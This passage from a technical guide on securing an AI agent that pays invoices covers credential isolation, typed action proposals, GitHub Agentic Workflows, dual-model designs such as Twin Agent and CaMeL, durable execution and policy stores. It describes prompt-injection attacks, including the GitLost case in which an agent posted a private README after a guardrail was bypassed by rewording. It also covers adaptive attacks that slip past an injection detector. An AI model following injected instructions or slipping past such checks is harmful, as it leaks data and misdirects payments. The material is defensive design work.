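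The proxy therefore needs limits that apply no matter which code calls it, such as a spending cap for each job and a short list of permitted models. It should also overwrite any key in the incoming request. Otherwise, a script could use the attacker's own key to send the invoice to the provider, at an address the firewall allows, and the attacker might then retrieve the invoice from his account. If the company wants only the agent program to use the proxy, it has to run model-written code in a separate sandbox with no route to the proxy.

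### A proposal with fixed fields

A worker without credentials cannot act on outside systems, so it has to describe the action for another component to perform. It could hand over a shell command, or a finished web request that lacks only the token, but both are hard to check. A shell command's effect depends on quoting, variables and the programs on the machine, and a gateway that ran it would be running an attacker's code next to the bank key. A web request can go to the right address and still contain an extra parameter that changes its meaning.

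A typed proposal is a record with fixed fields, each of which accepts only certain kinds of value. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) prefers such declarations to commands because software can inspect, log and modify them before anything happens. The invoice worker's proposal for one payment could look like this:

```json
{
  "operation": "pay_invoice",
  "target": "supplier:S-1042",
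  "arguments": {
    "invoice_number": "INV-2291",
    "order_number": "PO-7710",
    "amount": "1840.00",
    "currency": "EUR"
  },
  "credential_reference": "bank-payments",
  "reason": "Matches order PO-7710 for 40 office chairs."
}
```

Later components must not trust any of these fields. A schema (a formal description of the fields and their types) can confirm that the amount is a number, but not that the company owes it.

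| Field | What an attacker could write | What later components should do |
|---|---|---|
| `operation` | An action unrelated to the job | Accept only the operations on this job's list |
| `target` | A different real supplier | Check in the ledger that the order belongs to this supplier |
| `arguments` | A higher amount, or an invoice already paid | Compare them with the ledger and with the gateway's record of payments |
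| `credential_reference` | The name of a more powerful credential | Work out the credential from the operation, and reject the proposal if the two differ |
| `reason` | "The finance director has approved this" | Show it to a human approver as unverified text, and never use it in a rule |

The proposal has no field for a bank account number. The payment process looks up the number in the ledger, so an invoice that includes the text "our bank details have changed" cannot redirect the money. The proposal also has no field for the sender or for an approval, because the control plane identifies the worker from its connection and approvals come from the policy store.

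GitHub also limits the agent's choice of target. If an issue triggers a workflow that posts comments, the comment goes to that issue by default, whatever issue number the agent supplies. The agent can choose the target only if the workflow's author has explicitly allowed it.

GitHub's specification also requires operations for reporting that there is nothing to do, that data is missing or that the work is incomplete. The invoice worker needs similar operations. If `pay_invoice` is the only valid output, a model that cannot find the order may invent one to fill in the field.

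### GitHub Agentic Workflows, step by step

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a working product that combines these pieces. GitHub hosts software repositories, and its Actions service runs scripts in response to events in them, such as someone opening an issue (a post that reports a bug or requests a change). With Agentic Workflows, a developer describes a job in plain language, and a compiler turns the description into an Actions script that runs a coding agent such as Copilot, Claude or Codex. GitHub released the product as a public preview on 11 June (GitHub, 2026).

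An ordinary Actions script runs everything on one virtual machine, where every process can see the same environment variables and configuration files. GitHub's *Under the hood*, an account of the design from March 2026, explains why this is dangerous for an agent that reads strangers' issues. A manipulated agent could search configuration files, SSH keys, workflow logs and Linux's `/proc` directory, which exposes details of running processes. It could then hide what it found in a public comment. An agentic workflow is supposed to prevent this as follows:

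1. The compiler checks the workflow's configuration. In strict mode it rejects write permissions for the agent and wildcards in the list of permitted domains.
2. Before the agent starts, one job checks whether the person who triggered the workflow may do so. Another cleans the text of the issue, for example by disabling HTML tags and removing links to unlisted sites.
3. The agent starts in its own container, in a job with read-only permissions. The container's private network leads to a firewall, which lets traffic through only to domains on the egress allowlist.
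4. A separate API proxy holds the model key and forwards the agent's model requests.
5. The MCP gateway, in another container, holds the credentials for the agent's tools. It starts each tool server in a container of its own, and the server for GitHub can only read.
6. To change something on GitHub, the agent calls a tool such as `create_issue`. The tool checks the arguments against a schema and adds a line to a file. Nothing on GitHub has changed yet.
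7. When the agent finishes, its job masks known secrets and uploads the file as an artefact, which Actions stores for later jobs.
8. A detection job downloads the artefact. A model with a security prompt reads the proposed changes and returns pass or fail. This job cannot write to GitHub either, and a fail ends the workflow.
9. Separate jobs run the proposals through fixed filters and then make the changes. Each should have only the permission for its kind of change, so a job that creates issues cannot modify code.

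The filters are deterministic: the same input always gives the same result. GitHub's specification requires them to check, in order, structure, number of operations, unsafe text, links, target repository, and references to other items. A failure at any point prevents the call to GitHub. If the author allows three new issues and the agent proposes four, the filters reject the whole batch.

The detection model gives weaker protection than the filters. It reads text that an attacker may have shaped, so an injection could target it too, and by default it uses the same model engine as the agent. It is meant to catch problems that are hard to write rules for, such as a backdoor in a plausible code change. Authors can add conventional scanners to the same job. If an attacker fools the detector, it can let a bad change through, but it cannot raise the limit on new issues or give the agent a write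 token.

Because the writes are buffered, the agent never receives their results during its run. To refer to a proposed issue in a later proposal, it uses a temporary identifier, which a later job replaces with the real issue number. The missing results matter little for the invoice worker, which can finish without the bank's response to the payment.

### Host files for coding tools

A coding agent needs compilers, interpreters and whatever else the project uses. GitHub exposed the virtual machine's files to the agent instead of installing these tools again inside the agent's container, which would have duplicated the existing setup and required more open network destinations.

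The March design mounts the machine's whole file system read-only in the container, in a folder called `/host`. Empty temporary folders cover selected paths, and the agent runs in a "chroot jail", which makes `/host` look like the top of the file system. The agent can run the machine's Python or Node.js from the usual location but cannot change those programs. Because the empty folders work as a list of forbidden paths, the agent can read anything left off the list, including credentials.

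GitHub's later documentation describes a different compromise. The container gets read-only access to only some of the system directories, but it can write to the home directory and `/tmp`. Any login files in the home directory matter less on a new virtual machine that is deleted after one job than on a company's own server, where credentials from earlier work may remain. A team that copies the design should check what is in that directory when the agent starts. The invoice worker can avoid the compromise because a PDF reader and the agent program fit easily into their own container image.

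### GitLost and the changes after March 2026

In July 2026 the security company Noma disclosed GitLost, an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the workflow Noma tested started when an issue was assigned, read the issue and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma's researchers opened a public issue that posed as a request from a sales executive, and the agent fetched the README from a private repository and posted it as a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that the researchers tried variations until adding the word "additionally" got past them.

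The reports describe no theft of credentials. The attack also did not need to break the separation between reading and writing, because the workflow's author had permitted comments and the agent posted one. The mistake was to let an agent that reads strangers' issues also read private repositories. According to GitHub's FAQ, reading other repositories requires a personal access token with access to them, so someone had to choose to grant that access. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* likewise blames the workflow's excessive permissions, along with a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording.

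The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports the researchers' view that the flaw cannot be fixed in code. A reader's comment in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) gives a reason. Programmers stopped SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by separating data from instructions, but an agent that handles requests is meant to treat a user's text as instructions. Even so, ordinary code can keep a private repository's text out of public comments.

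*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes GitHub's system when it labelled data from private repositories but did not yet block leaks. The 1 October 2026 version of the specification includes a default guard against data flowing from private to public places, and strict mode rejects attempts to turn it off. The guard applies to what GitHub calls "private workflows". GitLost began with an issue in a public repository, so a team with a similar workflow should test whether the guard covers it.

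The filter that GitHub Next describes limits what the agent reads by ranking content according to its author's standing and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. Merged code ranks highest, followed by content from the project's own members, then other contributors, then strangers. The MCP gateway hides anything below the workflow's threshold, and on public repositories it shows only members' content by default. A workflow that sorts incoming bug reports has to lower the threshold, because strangers write many of the reports. Its read access should then cover only that public repository, a limit that GitHub's MCP gateway can enforce with a list of permitted repositories.

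The October specification also describes an attack through files that the agent shares with more privileged software. The agent can write to the project's working folder, and the server that records its proposals searches that folder for copies of repositories and runs Git there. An attacker could have the agent plant a Git configuration file that names a different repository, or one with settings that make Git run a command the attacker chose. That command would run in a process that holds a GitHub token. GitHub's countermeasures include checking a list of repository copies that the compiler provides before searching the folder, and using only a Git command that reads settings without running programs.

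The specification contradicts itself, because its architecture diagram gives the recording server no access to GitHub's API, but in its description of the attack the same server holds the token. Anyone who borrows the design should check which is true of their version. The lesson for the invoice company is that its payment process should never run programs or load settings from a folder the worker can write to.

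Similarly, if a run that reads strangers' text saves notes to a shared cache and a more trusted run later loads them, an attacker's text can get into the trusted run. GitHub therefore keeps separate caches for different trust levels and lets data flow only from higher levels to lower ones. An invoice worker that keeps notes on suppliers between jobs would need a similar rule.

### Separate models for reading and planning

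In GitHub's design, the same model reads a stranger's issue and decides what to do about it. Another line of research uses a separate model for each job. In the four-part design, neither model would hold a credential, so both would be parts of the model worker.

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model sees the user's request and chooses the tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answers in variables and passes their values to a tool when it runs. The privileged model might decide to "propose payment of AMOUNT for ORDER" without seeing either value. Because it never reads the white paragraph in the invoice, it can't follow the instructions there. The paragraph can still cause the quarantined model to report 18,400 euros when the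 invoice is for 1,840, so the ledger check remains necessary.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, takes this further. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program before the system reads anything untrusted. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and applies rules before each tool call. For example, a rule could forbid sending a confidential file to an address that came from an email.

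Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, argue that such plans are too rigid for many jobs. An agent that fixes bugs has to run the code, look at the error and change its approach, which a plan from before the first test cannot anticipate. Their own design lets a little text through:

1. The Explore Agent reads everything, including the untrusted text, and can also see what the Safe Agent has done so far. It cannot take privileged actions.
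2. At each step it may send the Safe Agent a hint of at most 100 characters, or 200 in one of the tests. Because it knows what the Safe Agent already knows, the hint needs to contain only what is missing.
3. A model that looks for prompt injection checks the hint and blocks it if it seems suspicious.
4. The Safe Agent, which has the tools, chooses the next action from the trusted information, its own history and the hint.

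The design relies on the observation that attacks which still work on recent models tend to need long texts. Hu and colleagues tested it on three sets of tasks. In SWE-bench-injected, the agent has to fix 232 real bugs, working from reports to which the researchers added an instruction to delete a file or write a secret code into a new file. AgentDojo has office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. The third set is 60 tasks from DecodingTrust-Agent that involve customer records and finance.

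| Test and model | Agent | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-injected, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two models, no communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini-2.5-Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
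| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini-3.5-Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

The comparisons with older designs are less impressive than they look. The two-model agent that completed no tasks had no channel between its models, so the model meant to fix the bug never received a description of it. Willison's pattern at least passes values through variables. Hu and colleagues cut CaMeL's retries from ten to three to save computing costs, and they put the original paper's result at about 35 percent, which is still far below Twin Agent's result. Twin Agent also did worse than the undefended agent on AgentDojo's Slack messaging tasks, completing 66.7 percent against 90.5 percent, which its overall average doesn't show.

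Hu and colleagues then attacked their own design with knowledge of how it works. They used another model to refine malicious hints over 100 rounds, and added text to the bug reports that told the Explore Agent to copy those hints word for word, which it did every time. At least one malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks. In 11 of those, or 4.7 percent of all tasks, the Safe Agent eventually did what the attacker wanted. When the researchers reran those 11 tasks five times each, none of the attacks worked again, so the original successes seem to be partly chance. An attacker who can file many bug reports could keep trying. Because of the cost, the researchers did not test an attack over several turns, and they offer no formal guarantee. Twin Agent also costs about twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

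For payments, the limit on hint length doesn't prevent the main danger, which is false data. A false amount and a false order number fit into 100 characters and can do harm without overriding anyone's instructions. The invoice company also has little need for an adaptive planner, since every invoice goes through the same steps. It can write those steps as ordinary code and use a single model to extract the invoice number, order number and amount into typed fields. Twin Agent makes more sense for a coding agent, whose next step depends on the result of the last one.

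### Harmful proposals that the rules allow

A worker that holds no secrets and produces correctly typed output can still propose something harmful that the rules permit. GitHub's specification lists this as a remaining risk, since the agent may produce content that looks legitimate and stays within every limit but is wrong for the situation.

Suppose a real supplier delivers 30 chairs and sends an invoice for the 40 that the company ordered. The supplier, order number and amount all match the ledger. The supplier also writes in the invoice that the warehouse has confirmed the full delivery, and the worker repeats this in the `reason` field. The company overpays, even though nobody has stolen or forged anything. An injected instruction could also make the worker report a genuine invoice as a duplicate. This moves no money and breaks no payment rule, so the company may only find out when the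 supplier complains.

The worker's interface can limit what the worker is able to propose. An operation called `pay_invoice` allows less than one called `transfer_money`, and a limit of one payment proposal per invoice prevents the worker from submitting several for the same invoice. To detect that chairs are missing from a delivery, the system needs a delivery record that the warehouse enters itself and the worker cannot edit.

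## Coordinating long-running work in the control plane

A large payment may wait three days for approval. In that time, a server may crash or the company may update its software. Each time, the control plane has to resume the job at the right step without paying twice.

Many programs do this with a status column in a database and a script that looks for unfinished rows. This works for two or three steps, but the developer has to write recovery code for every place where the job could stop. With durable execution, the developer writes the job as an ordinary function, and an engine records enough to continue it after a crash. The invoice job could look like this in simplified code:

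```python
def pay_one_invoice(invoice_id):
    proposal = activity("propose", invoice_id)   # model worker
    activity("check", proposal)                  # compare with the ledger
    approval = wait_for_approval(proposal)       # may take days
    activity("pay", proposal, approval)          # payment process
    activity("mark_paid", invoice_id)            # update the ledger
```

### Event history and replay

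Temporal, a widely used engine, calls such a function a workflow and each outside call in it an activity. (The program that runs this code is a "Worker" in Temporal's vocabulary, which is a different thing from the model worker.) For each job the engine keeps an event history, a log that only grows. Recovery works as follows:

1. The code reaches `propose`. It sends a command to the Temporal service, which adds an event to the history and hands the activity to a process that can run it.
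2. The activity returns the model's proposal, and the service stores it as another event.
3. The code runs `check` in the same way and then waits for approval.
4. The machine fails.
5. Another machine runs the function again from the top. At `propose`, the engine finds the stored proposal and returns it without running the activity. It does the same for `check`.
6. The code reaches the wait and finds no later event, so the job is back where it was.

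Mistral AI describes the same mechanism in its workflow product. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) discusses Temporal alongside Anthropic's session log, which avoids this rerun because a new harness continues from the last event.

Replay requires deterministic workflow code, meaning the same input always leads to the same calls in the same order. Temporal gives the example of a workflow that reads the local clock and waits until noon if it is still morning. If the workflow first runs at 11:00 and is replayed at 15:00, the replay skips the wait. Its next command then doesn't match the history, and the engine reports an error. Workflow code therefore has to get the time, random numbers and outside data through the engine, which stores the values and returns them on replay.

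A new version of the code can cause the same mismatch while an invoice waits for approval. Temporal recommends keeping old versions running for the jobs that started on them. This leaves a security gap, because a check the company adds on Tuesday does not apply to Monday's invoices. Any check that must cover every payment therefore belongs in the gateway.

Replay also does little to detect tampering. Temporal matches a stored activity by its type and ID but does not compare its arguments or result. If someone with access to the job database changed the amount in a stored proposal, the workflow would continue with the new amount.

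### Recording the model's answer

A model can give different answers to the same input, so a model call has to be an activity whose result the engine stores. Suppose the model proposes paying 1,840 euros, the finance director approves, and then the machine fails. If replay called the model again, it might misread the amount as 18,400 or decide that the invoice is a duplicate. The job's approval would then no longer match its proposal. Each restart would also create another chance for an injected paragraph that works one time in twenty to succeed.

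*Tracking State Footprints* (2026), a paper on transactions between agents, proposes logging every model output and tool response for this reason. The system described in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) caches these responses, so replay makes no new model calls.

The engine stores the model's answer only when the activity returns, so if the process fails just before that, a retry calls the model again. Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration* warns developers who display output as it arrives that a retry is "an independently sampled answer rather than a continuation". The retry does no harm if nobody acts on an answer before it is in the history, so an approval screen should show the stored proposal, not the live output.

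*LogAct* (2026) points out that durable workflows are a poorer fit for agents. Workflow engines are designed for steps that a developer has laid out in advance, with a written action to undo each one, whereas an agent's model chooses its steps as it goes. The invoice job mostly avoids this problem because its steps are ordinary code. A coding agent can still store every tool call as an activity, but nobody will have written an undo action for each shell command it might run.

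### The states of a payment

| State | What has happened | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The control plane has stored the worker's proposal | Checked; failed |
| Checked | The payment process has compared the proposal with the ledger | Waiting for approval; dispatched, if the rules require no approval |
| Waiting for approval | An approver has received the request | Dispatched; failed, if the approver refuses or the time runs out |
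| Dispatched | The control plane has told the payment process to pay, and the bank may have the request | Confirmed; failed; unknown |
| Confirmed | The bank has booked the payment | None |
| Failed | The payment did not happen, and no request is still under way | A new proposal |
| Unknown | The system cannot tell whether the bank has acted | Confirmed or failed, after reconciliation |

The control plane must record a request as "dispatched" before it is sent. Otherwise, after a crash, the control plane can't distinguish a payment that may have gone out from one that never did. Temporal does this automatically by storing the scheduled activity before any process runs it.

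If the bank answers that the account is closed, the payment has failed, but if it does not answer within 30 seconds, the outcome is unknown because the bank may still have paid. Developers often treat "unknown" as a kind of failure because both can begin with an error message.

"Confirmed" also needs a strict meaning. *Tracking State Footprints* asks outside systems to report when an effect is durable and visible, because accepting a request is only a promise to process it. A bank may accept a payment on Friday and reject it on Monday. Once the bank accepts the payment, the control plane should stop sending the request but leave the job in "dispatched" until the bank has booked it.

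### A crash after the bank accepts

Suppose the bank accepts the 1,840 euros, and the control plane's machine fails before the engine stores the result. The history contains a scheduled `pay` activity with no outcome, just as it would if the request had never been sent. Temporal's *Activity Execution* explains that the engine relies on a timeout to detect the lost task, then runs the activity again. Temporal's *Activity Definition* warns developers that this kind of crash can cause duplicate charges.

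According to Temporal's *What is idempotency?*, Temporal retries an activity without limit by default, so the activity runs at least once. With a limit of one attempt, it runs at most once, and possibly not at all. AWS offers a similar choice in its own engine, but its at-most-once option covers only a single attempt, so a developer who leaves the retry policy on can still trigger a second payment.

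Neither setting makes the bank pay exactly once. Temporal guarantees that the workflow receives one completion, but the activity may have run several times before that. The bank's books and the event history are separate records, and a crash can occur after one is written and before the other. *L3M* (2026) describes a log-based runtime for agents that has the same limitation and leaves it to the outside service to reconcile such a call or make the retry safe.

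Suppose the company has grown to 10,000 payments a month, and a crash falls in this interval once per 2,000 payments. If each crash leads to one retry and the bank pays whatever it receives, blind retry produces 10,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5 expected duplicates a month. At 1,840 euros each, the company overpays by 9,200 euros a month on average. If the crashes are independent, the chance of a month without a duplicate is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7 percent.

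At the same rate, a company with 20 invoices a week would pay one invoice twice about every two years, so it would probably not find the fault in testing. The crash rate is an assumption, and real crashes are often not independent. A slow bank can make hundreds of requests time out in one afternoon, and each timeout, like a crash, leaves it unclear whether the payment went through.

An idempotency key prevents a second payment. The payment process sends a unique identifier with the request, and the bank looks it up in its database. If the key is new, the bank stores it and pays; otherwise, it does not pay again. The key has no effect if the bank ignores it.

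It is safer to tie the idempotency key to the payment than to build it from the workflow run and activity IDs, as Temporal suggests. Those IDs stay the same when the engine retries, but if someone starts a second job for the same invoice, that job gets a new key and the bank pays again. The payment process can instead generate a random key when it first receives an approved payment, store it with the supplier and invoice number before calling the bank, and reuse it for later requests about that invoice. The model worker must not choose the key, because an attacker could attach a new one to each copy of a request.

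The payment company Stripe also compares the contents of repeated requests and, according to its *Idempotent requests*, returns an error if a key is reused with different parameters. If a workflow fault caused a second model call and the model misread the amount, this check would stop the altered payment.

The `pay` activity should only send the payment. Temporal repeats a whole activity when any part of it fails, so if `pay` also updated the ledger, a failed ledger update would send the payment again.

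### When the bank forgets the key

Stripe may delete an idempotency key once it is 24 hours old. Lead Bank keeps keys for 48 hours, and Plane may let them expire after 30 days. Once a key is gone, the service treats a request that carries it as new.

Suppose the crash happens at 17:00 on Friday and nobody restarts the control plane until 9:00 on Monday, 64 hours later. The engine finds the unfinished `pay` activity and retries it with the original key. By then, Lead Bank's copy of the key would have expired and Stripe might have deleted its own, so the supplier could receive 3,680 euros. If one in twenty of the five monthly retries came this late, the company would still make about three duplicate payments a year despite using keys.

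Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to retry with the same key and parameters for the first 24 hours, then stop and reconcile the outcome. The payment process should enforce this limit from its own record of the first request, with some margin. A limit in the control plane alone is weaker because an operator can reset the job there and start the retries over.

### Reconciling an unknown payment

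To reconcile a payment, the company compares its own record with the bank's:

1. The control plane stops the retries and sets the state to "unknown".
2. The payment process asks the bank for all payments to that supplier since the first request. It looks for the unique reference that it put in the payment.
3. If the bank has booked the payment, the state becomes "confirmed". If the bank rejected it, the state becomes "failed".
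4. If the bank's list shows nothing, the state stays "unknown" until the bank states that it will not process the request.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong, because an empty list on Monday morning may only mean that the bank has not yet booked Friday's payments. The company can try again with a new key only after the state is "failed".

*Tracking State Footprints* suggests that a fresh agent could use the record of a half-finished task to work out how to complete it. That may help with a half-edited code repository. For a payment, a few lines of ordinary code can check the reference and amount against the bank statement. Bank statements can also contain text written by suppliers, so having a model read them would give attackers another place to inject instructions.

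Running the same comparison every day over all payments also finds payments with no corresponding job. Such a payment may mean that someone has bypassed the control plane.

### Who may write to the history

The model worker must not be able to edit the history or mark its own proposal as approved. In Temporal, an approval can arrive as a signal, which is a message sent to a waiting workflow from outside. According to Temporal's *Roles and permissions*, the standard "Write" permission in its cloud service lets a program fetch and complete tasks, and also start, signal, cancel, terminate and reset workflows. If the model worker fetched its tasks with this permission, an attacker who took over the worker could send a false approval for the attacker's own payment.

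Giving the model worker no Temporal login is simpler than giving it a custom Temporal role with narrower permissions. An activity in the control plane can pass the invoice to the worker and store the proposal it returns. *L3M* similarly lets only a single process write to the log, while other components may only post messages.

Temporal's integration with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, instead runs the agent loop inside the workflow, and the process that makes the model calls needs the model key. This layout would move the invoice company's loop into the control plane, as in Coder's product, and bring back some of the risk that the split removed. The company should at least send the model calls through its intake process so that the key stays there.

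Two of the integration's examples also need changes before anyone uses them with real invoices. The sample approval function approves every request. The local sandbox copies the whole environment of its host process, including any model key, into each program the agent runs. Temporal recommends this sandbox only for local development with trusted prompts.

The control plane should store only references to credentials. Temporal records the arguments and results of every activity, so a bank token passed as an argument would end up in the history and its backups. Unless the company encrypts the data, anyone who can open the job in the web interface could read the token. Nobody can remove a single entry from the history, so the company would have to replace the token.

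For a high-risk action such as a payment, the gateway still has to check the approval record itself, because "approved" in the control plane's history may come from a bug or a stolen login. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* similarly recommends putting checks next to the tool that causes the effect, because checks on the agent as a whole do not cover every tool call. For a low-risk action, such as fetching the next email, the gateway only needs to verify that the request came from the control plane.

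### Sensitive data and separate tenants

The invoice job's history may contain supplier names, bank details and the full text of invoices. Temporal's *Payload encryption* says the server does not encrypt this content, and that any client with access to the namespace (a separate area for a group of workflows) can read anything the developer leaves unencrypted.

The developer can add a codec, a piece of code that encrypts the content before it reaches the Temporal service. According to Temporal's *Codecs and Encryption*, the content is then readable only on the client and on the machines that run workflows and activities. Encryption protects the content from someone who steals the job database, but not from someone who takes over the workflow process. Staff who want to read histories in the web interface need a codec server to decrypt them. A single call to that server can decode sensitive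 data, so the company should restrict access to it as tightly as access to the data itself.

Error messages and call stacks stay unencrypted unless the developer turns on a separate setting, so a failed bank request could expose the account number that the codec hides elsewhere. *Encrypt Cadence History Payloads (And Know What You Didn't Encrypt)* (Burns, 2026) describes similar gaps in Cadence, a workflow engine used at Uber. Activity names, timeouts and event types remain readable, so an outsider can still see that a job made a payment and when. Temporal's list of data that a codec can encrypt also omits workflow IDs, so the company should not put supplier names in them.

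Burns uses AES-256-GCM, a method that adds a tag to each encrypted payload. If someone changes the payload, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. This would catch the altered amount that replay misses, but not an older valid payload copied over a newer one, unless the tag also covers the payload's place in the history.

Encryption keys are slow to change because the history is fixed. Burns recommends deploying code that can decrypt with either key but encrypts only with the new one, then keeping the old key until every job that began before the change has finished. If invoices wait weeks for approval, the old key must stay available for weeks. An auditor who wants to read finished jobs will need it even longer, so the company should archive it somewhere the running system cannot reach.

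If the invoice company starts handling payments for other firms, each firm should have its own namespace and encryption key. Temporal Cloud gives its two highest account roles administrator rights over every namespace, so separate namespaces alone would not keep those administrators out. They still could not read the encrypted content if they had no access to the firms' keys.

### Cancelling a payment

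Temporal's *Activities* distinguishes cancellation, a request for a workflow to stop and run its cleanup code, from termination, which ends the workflow at once with no cleanup. When a workflow is cancelled before dispatch, its cleanup code revokes the approval so that a delayed request cannot use it.

After a payment request is dispatched, the bank may already have it, and stopping the workflow does not withdraw it. The cleanup code should track the payment until its status is confirmed, failed or unknown. If an operator terminates the job instead, the payment may still go through, but the control plane will no longer be waiting for the bank's response.

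Workflow engines often undo finished steps with compensating actions. For a payment, this would mean asking the supplier or the bank to return the money, and either may refuse. A refund request also needs its own rules and approval, because an attacker could misuse one that ran without checks.

### Injected text after a restart

An attacker's text stays in the log after a process restarts, even though the restart clears any attacker code from memory. In *L3M*, the log alone determines what the model sees, so a resumed session gets the same input as before, including any paragraph hidden in white text on an invoice. Replay makes no model calls, so the model sees that paragraph again only at the next new call.

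Temporal shows how to carry a conversation into a new workflow when the old history grows too long, but any injected text would be carried over too. If an approver sends a question back to the agent on Thursday, text that arrived on Monday can still influence the answer. A summary of the conversation may make this worse by keeping the attacker's instruction but omitting that it came from an invoice.

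The invoice company can avoid most of this by ending the model's part once the control plane has stored the proposal. If a later step needs a model, the control plane can start a new worker with only the fields it needs, such as the order number and the amount, but those fields are still untrusted.

A coding agent usually needs more of its conversation. *L3M* can rebuild a session from an earlier part of the log, so an operator who finds injected text can continue from before it arrived. The model's context no longer includes what happened after that point, but rebuilding the session doesn't restore files the agent deleted or recall messages it sent. The operator has to check the full log for those effects before letting the agent continue, because the agent may otherwise repeat them.

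## Storing policy and approving actions

Before paying an invoice, the payment process needs rules to check the request against. For larger amounts, it also needs proof that a person approved the payment. Both must come from a place the model worker cannot write to.

### Writing, storing, deciding and enforcing

The policy store holds rules written by someone at the company, for example that two people must approve any payment above 5,000 euros. For each request, a policy engine applies the rules and returns a decision, which the execution gateway enforces by making or refusing the call. A simple agent may do all of this in one `if` statement, so anyone who can edit the agent's code can raise a spending limit.

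Microsoft's Agent Control Specification separates deciding from enforcing. A policy returns one of four verdicts (allow, warn, deny or escalate), and the program that hosts the agent applies it. If that program is the model worker, an attacker who takes it over can ignore a "deny". The component that holds the credential should therefore enforce the verdict, because nobody can make the payment without that credential.

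The engine should be ordinary code rather than a second model, which injected text could also fool. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies fixed rules to security labels on agents, tools and databases to decide whether to block an action, ask the user or allow it. None of the attacks in the paper's benchmark tests succeeded.

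### The control plane's database or a separate service

Storing the rules in the control plane's own database takes the least work, because the company has one fewer service to patch and one backup covers everything. But an attacker who took over the control plane could then raise the payment limit or insert an approval, and the payment process would accept either. The control plane is also an attractive target because it handles the worker's output and connects to nearly every other component.

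With a separate policy store, the control plane can request an approval and read the answer, but it cannot write approvals or rules. A simpler compromise keeps the rules on the control plane's database server under a different account and gives the control plane read-only access. This prevents an attacker with the control plane's login from changing the rules, but it doesn't stop one who becomes administrator of the database server.

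### Central decisions or signed copies

When the policy store makes decisions centrally, the payment process sends it every request and waits for an answer, so a new rule applies to the next request. The drawbacks are that an outage of the store stops all payments and that the store needs access to the ledger's data to make any decision.

The alternative is to give each gateway a copy of the rules. Kong's *AI Gateway architecture* describes this arrangement for a proxy that handles model and tool traffic. Kong runs the control plane, and customers run the proxy nodes. The control plane distributes configuration but does not schedule jobs, so it corresponds to the policy store in the four-part design.

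1. A node starts, identifies itself with a certificate and downloads its configuration.
2. When an administrator changes a policy, the control plane notifies the connected nodes. Each node pulls the new version, which has its own hash.
3. The node applies the policies to each request and forwards the ones they permit. Requests never pass through the control plane, and by default it does not see their contents.
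4. Node and control plane exchange a message every 30 seconds. If the control plane hears nothing for 45 seconds, it marks the node as disconnected.

A gateway must also verify that its copy of the policy is genuine. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used policy engine, can check a signature on each file of rules it downloads. If the signing key is on a different machine from the store, an attacker who takes over the store cannot forge new rules. The attacker could still send an old signed version with higher limits, so the gateway should refuse any version number lower than the last one it accepted.

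Signed copies suit the invoice company because the payment process already reads the ledger and keeps its own record of payments, so it can decide without sending that data elsewhere.

### When the copy is out of date

Suppose the payment process loses its connection to the store at 9:00. At 9:05 someone suspects fraud and lowers the payment limit from 20,000 euros to 2,000. Kong's nodes keep using their last known configuration when they cannot reach the control plane. A payment process that did the same would still apply the 20,000 euro limit.

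Kong's choice is reasonable for its purpose, since stopping would break every application that uses a model. But an invoice can nearly always wait an hour, so the payment process could stop paying if it has not confirmed its copy for 15 minutes, while the intake process continues to fetch mail.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) can save its rules to disk and start from that file when the server it downloads them from is unreachable, according to its documentation. After a long shutdown, the file may be weeks old. OPA's status report includes the active revision and the times of the last successful download and activation, according to *package bundle*, the reference page for its Go code. A monitoring program can raise an alarm when these are out of date.

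These times offer less protection against a hijacked store, which could keep answering that nothing has changed. An expiry time inside the signed file limits how long it can do this. Someone then has to sign a fresh file every few hours, even if the rules stay the same, which usually means keeping the signing key on a machine that is always running.

### Who may change a rule

A rule change needs at least as much protection as the largest payment. The finance department can write the limits, and a second person can review them. The publishing software signs only reviewed versions and gives each one the next version number. Every decision in the log should include that number so an auditor can see which rules applied at the time.

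In an emergency, any staff member on duty should be able to block a supplier or stop all payments without a second signature, because a mistaken stop only causes a delay. An emergency change that loosens a rule should require two people's approval and expire automatically.

Often nobody needs to loosen a rule. If the heating fails in January and the only available plumber is not in the ledger, two directors can pay him through the bank's website. Switching off the known-supplier rule for an afternoon would also let the agent pay any other unknown supplier who sent an invoice that day.

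### A policy for paying invoices

The invoice company's rules could look like this:

```text
policy pay_invoice, version 14        (amounts in euros)

conditions_met =
    supplier.status == "active"
    and invoice.status == "unpaid"
    and order.supplier == request.supplier
    and order.amount_due == request.amount
    and request.amount <= 20000
    and paid_today + request.amount <= 50000

approvers_needed =
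    0 if request.amount <= 1000
    1 if request.amount <= 5000
    2 otherwise

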